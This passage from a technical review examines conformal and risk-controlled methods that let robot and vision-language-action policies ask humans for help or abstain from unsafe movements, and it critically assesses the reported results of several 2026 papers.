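where the sum runs over the possible intentions. Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movement sequences end at the right hole. The table uses invented numbers.

| Option | If right-handed (probability 0.7) | If left-handed (probability 0.3) | Combined |
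|---|---|---|---|
| Block in the right hole | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 0.30, both options remain, so the robot asks which hand the person uses. If the answer is "right", it inserts the block. If the answer is "left", only "none of the above" remains, and the robot asks a person to steer it by remote control. The researchers later use such corrections to train a small model that adjusts the original policy's movements.

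"None of the above" doesn't prove that the robot can't carry out the action, because a policy that produces the right outcome one time in ten will miss it in all ten samples 35 percent of the time.

Like KnowNo, Yuan and colleagues give each calibration task one score, based on its worst step. At each step, they use the least probable correct option, whereas KnowNo uses the most probable one. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains all the correct options at every step. It also makes the robot ask more often. If there are two bins, "Put the cup in a bin" has two correct options, so the robot should ask even if the person doesn't care which bin it uses.

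The guarantee assumes that the world model predicts outcomes accurately and that Gemini describes them correctly. It also doesn't cover what happens after the system asks a question. The system then uses the answer to rewrite the instruction and checks again until one option remains, but the calibration tasks don't include these repeated checks.

In the main hardware test, a Franka robot arm put a cup into one of two bins. The researchers calibrated on 80 tasks with α = 0.15 and ran 20 trials with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones. The table includes Forewarn, an earlier method that also predicts outcomes but has no calibrated threshold.

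| System on the real arm | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions | Failed actions in 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 26 |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% | 10 |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% | 3 |
| Same, after training on corrections | 90% | 80% | 6 |

Calibration and asking questions reduced failed actions from 10 to 3. Training on the corrections then raised the success rate, but failed actions rose again to 6. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Before training, the robot correctly recognised in six trials that it needed help. After training, it never asked for a correction, and some of its additional attempts failed.

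Yuan and colleagues cite the final average success rate of 85 percent as support for their theorem. But the theorem concerns the options in the set, and success also depends on the robot's skill. The test instructions also came from the same 80 sentences as the calibration instructions, so the result provides little evidence about new wordings. In simulation, where the robot had to place a square nut on a peg, final success was only 70 percent with clear instructions and 65 percent with ambiguous ones.

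The method reduced the work for people. On the real cup task, a person had to intervene for 6 percent of the time steps, compared with 10 percent when someone watched and corrected the robot at will. However, the researchers counted each question as a single time step, which makes answering look like almost no work.

### Abstaining when every movement looks unsafe

Many systems generate several movements and carry out the one with the best score, even if all of them are bad. In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) let the robot abstain instead. They tested this only in simulation, mainly with a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT that proposed eight movements at a time.

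A movement counted as unsafe mainly when the robot pressed too hard on something. With a single limit of 50 newtons for all objects, 45 percent of movements counted as unsafe, but expert demonstrations with butter also exceeded that limit 92 percent of the time. The researchers therefore used expert demonstrations to set a separate limit for each object, which reduced the unsafe share to 8.6 percent.

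The score that worked came from a small network trained to predict unsafe force from the camera images, the arm's position, the proposed movement and the task. The robot abstains if the chosen movement scores above a threshold set by conformal risk control. With α = 0.05, it acted on 80 percent of decisions, and 3.1 percent of its actions were unsafe. With an ordinary threshold tuned on held-out data, it acted on 79 percent of decisions, and 3.4 percent of its actions were unsafe, but that threshold comes without a guarantee.

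Singh and colleagues state that, on average, at most 5 percent of executed actions will be unsafe. Their rule guarantees less, because it limits only the joint error rate, which here is the share of all decisions that lead to an unsafe action.

The paper's reported success rates are also doubtful. Without abstention, the robot succeeded 68 percent of the time. If a rule abstained on 9 percent of decisions, and the robot would have failed at all of them, the success rate on the rest would be 68/91, or 75 percent. That is the highest rate possible, but the paper reports 83 percent.

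The most useful finding concerns a score that did not work. Disagreement among samples seems a natural measure of a robot's uncertainty, and it often helps with language models. But *BOKBO* creates its samples by adding random noise to a single proposed movement:

sample = proposed movement + σ × random noise

Here σ sets the strength of the noise. Subtracting one sample from another cancels the proposed movement and leaves only σ times the difference between two random numbers. Disagreement among the samples therefore contains no information about the robot's confidence. In the experiment, this disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with σ and close to zero with unsafe actions. The learned score's correlation with unsafe actions had a magnitude of 0.38.

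The researchers then raised the temperature and sampled movements from the VLA's own probabilities. Disagreement among the samples now had a correlation of about 0.2 with unsafe actions, because these samples reflect the model's uncertainty. The learned score still correlated more strongly, at 0.40.

The learned score has to match the robot and its settings. When a score trained on OpenVLA-OFT was used with another VLA, π0-FAST, the unsafe share of executed actions stayed within 5 percent in only 42 percent of data splits, compared with 86 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. Raising σ to 0.25, above the calibration data's maximum of 0.20, increased the unsafe share to 8.7 percent, about the same as without abstention.

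### Calibrating on complete attempts

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, November 2026) presents R2-VLA, a system that uses whole attempts at a task, rather than individual movements, to calibrate the threshold at which the robot asks for help. A threshold for individual movements doesn't show how often the robot will finish its task, because a movement can differ from an expert's and still work, and several small errors can add up to a failure.

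R2-VLA gives a vision-language-action model (VLA) a memory of expert demonstrations and retrieves four similar ones before each decision. A small network uses the VLA's internal activations to predict how far the VLA's next movement will be from an expert's. This predicted distance is the uncertainty score, and if it exceeds the threshold, an expert supplies the movement.

The researchers run every calibration task from start to finish at each of ten candidate thresholds and count the failures. They use Learn Then Test to determine which thresholds pass, and the system uses the one with the lowest help rate. With 95 percent probability, the robot's true failure rate is then at most α.

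The robot must make separate attempts at each threshold because accepting help at one step changes what it sees later. A stricter threshold does not necessarily reduce failures, so Learn Then Test is suitable here but conformal risk control is not.

R2-VLA counts failed attempts whatever their cause, including clumsy movements and bad advice. Unlike KnowNo, it therefore doesn't have to assume perfect answers or perfect execution, as long as neither the robot nor the helper changes between calibration and use. If the helper isn't good enough to reach the target, no threshold should pass.

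The drawback is that calibrating with ten thresholds and 200 tasks requires 2,000 attempts. At two minutes each, they would take about 67 hours on a real robot, with an expert on call throughout. Liu and colleagues worked only in simulation, where the expert was another trained model. The table shows averages over four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| VLA, in simulation | Success without help | Success with R2-VLA | Help rate | Success with random help at the same rate |
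|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% | 54.9% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% | 60.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% | 65.5% |

Help at random moments was much less useful, so the score identifies steps where help matters. Still, the expert chose about half of π0-FAST's movements for a gain of 9 percentage points.

Success reached the target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task group. The targets were modest, between 35 and 80 percent, and most results were only slightly above them. Such narrow margins are odd because the calibration test is strict. For a target of 80 percent success, a threshold passes only with at most 25 failures in 200 attempts (87.5 percent success), or at most 2 failures in 50. Yet in a test with 50 calibration attempts, π0-FAST succeeded on only 79 percent of new attempts in one task group. A robot with that success rate would have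 less than a one in a thousand chance of failing at most twice in 50 attempts. Either the calibration attempts were easier than the test attempts or the researchers did not apply the rule as described, so the experiment is weak evidence for the guarantee.

### When the robot learns from the help it gets

R2-VLA can add the expert's corrections to its memory. The VLA itself stays the same, but it retrieves different demonstrations, which changes its movements and uncertainty scores. So the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds, even if the robot has improved.

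Liu and colleagues divide deployment into rounds. During a round, the memory and the threshold stay fixed, and the system stores new corrections separately. At the end of the round, it adds them to the memory and recalibrates the threshold with fresh attempts. The method allows a 5 percent chance of a bad threshold across all rounds combined and divides it among them. With five rounds, each gets 1 percent, which makes the test stricter. The developer also has to choose the number of rounds beforehand.

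In simulation, π0-FAST needed less help and succeeded more often as its memory grew. The best threshold rose in some rounds and fell in others, so no simple adjustment could have replaced recalibration. A robot that used each correction immediately would have no guarantee until its next calibration. Yuan and colleagues also recalibrate after training on corrections, since the policy then generates different movements.

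### What a question costs

None of these thresholds accounts for how much a question bothers the person. Feliren and colleagues illustrate this for navigation with a DUET simulation in which the robot can also wait to ask for help until its prediction set contains more than a chosen number of moves. The table also shows how much each additional percentage point of help improves success.

| Ask when the set has more than | Help rate | Routes completed | Gain per extra point of help |
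|---|---|---|---|
| (never ask) | 0% | 71.2% | – |
| 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% | 0.9 points |
| 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% | 0.5 points |
| 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% | 0.2 points |

The first questions help most. If an operator would accept one more point of help for at least 0.4 points of success, the best of these cut-offs is to ask when more than 8 moves remain in the set. But the robot then often acts with several moves remaining, choosing the one it ranks as most likely. Coverage means only that the set contains the right move, so it no longer limits how often the robot makes a wrong move. The researchers compared the cut-offs on the test routes, so a developer would have to choose one using separate data.

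A planner can instead account for the penalty on each action when it chooses what to do. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) study robots that have to find the object an instruction refers to (visual grounding). Their planner can ask an open question, point out an object and ask for confirmation, grasp an object, or move an obstacle. It compares sequences of these actions by their expected reward, which includes a reward for completing the task and a penalty for each action. If the target may be under a box, for example, lifting the box can be more useful than asking another question.

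A planner that weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking needs accurate probabilities. If a wrong grasp is as bad as asking 20 questions, and one question would settle whether the grasp is right, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5 percent. If it estimates that chance at 2 percent when it is really 10 percent, it will act when it should ask. A conformal threshold tolerates inaccurate probabilities, but it doesn't account for how bad each mistake is.

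Zhang and colleagues get their probabilities from outside the model by looking up labelled examples similar to each object and checking how often the vision-language model was right about them. A lack of similar examples is also a sign that the case is unfamiliar. With the model Molmo, this raised the score for ranking correct matches above incorrect ones from 69.5 to 80.9 out of 100 on one set of photos. Measuring the model's consistency across five slightly altered copies of each input scored 82.5, and combining the methods scored 88.3. Unlike in *BOKBO*, altering the input reveals something about the model here, because the model has to respond to each copy.

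The researchers also built a conformal version, which keeps every object above a threshold and asks about each in turn until it finds the target. In tests with simulated answers, this version found the right objects more often than KnowNo for the same number of questions. These tests did not include the cost-weighing planner. The paper uses the same labelled examples to estimate the probabilities and to set the conformal threshold. A strict guarantee would need separate examples for each, because otherwise a calibration example's own label could be among the neighbours used to estimate its probabilities.

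The planner ran on a real Fetch robot, which followed instructions such as "pick all medical objects" in 70 trials. The planner and two simpler policies that used the same uncertainty estimates succeeded significantly more often than GPT-5.1, which chose actions without explicit estimates and often committed to a wrong object too early. The statistical test compares robots with and without these estimates, so it doesn't show whether weighing costs is better than using a conformal threshold. The labelled examples all came from public datasets rather than the robot's surroundings, so a threshold calibrated on them would have had no coverage guarantee there.
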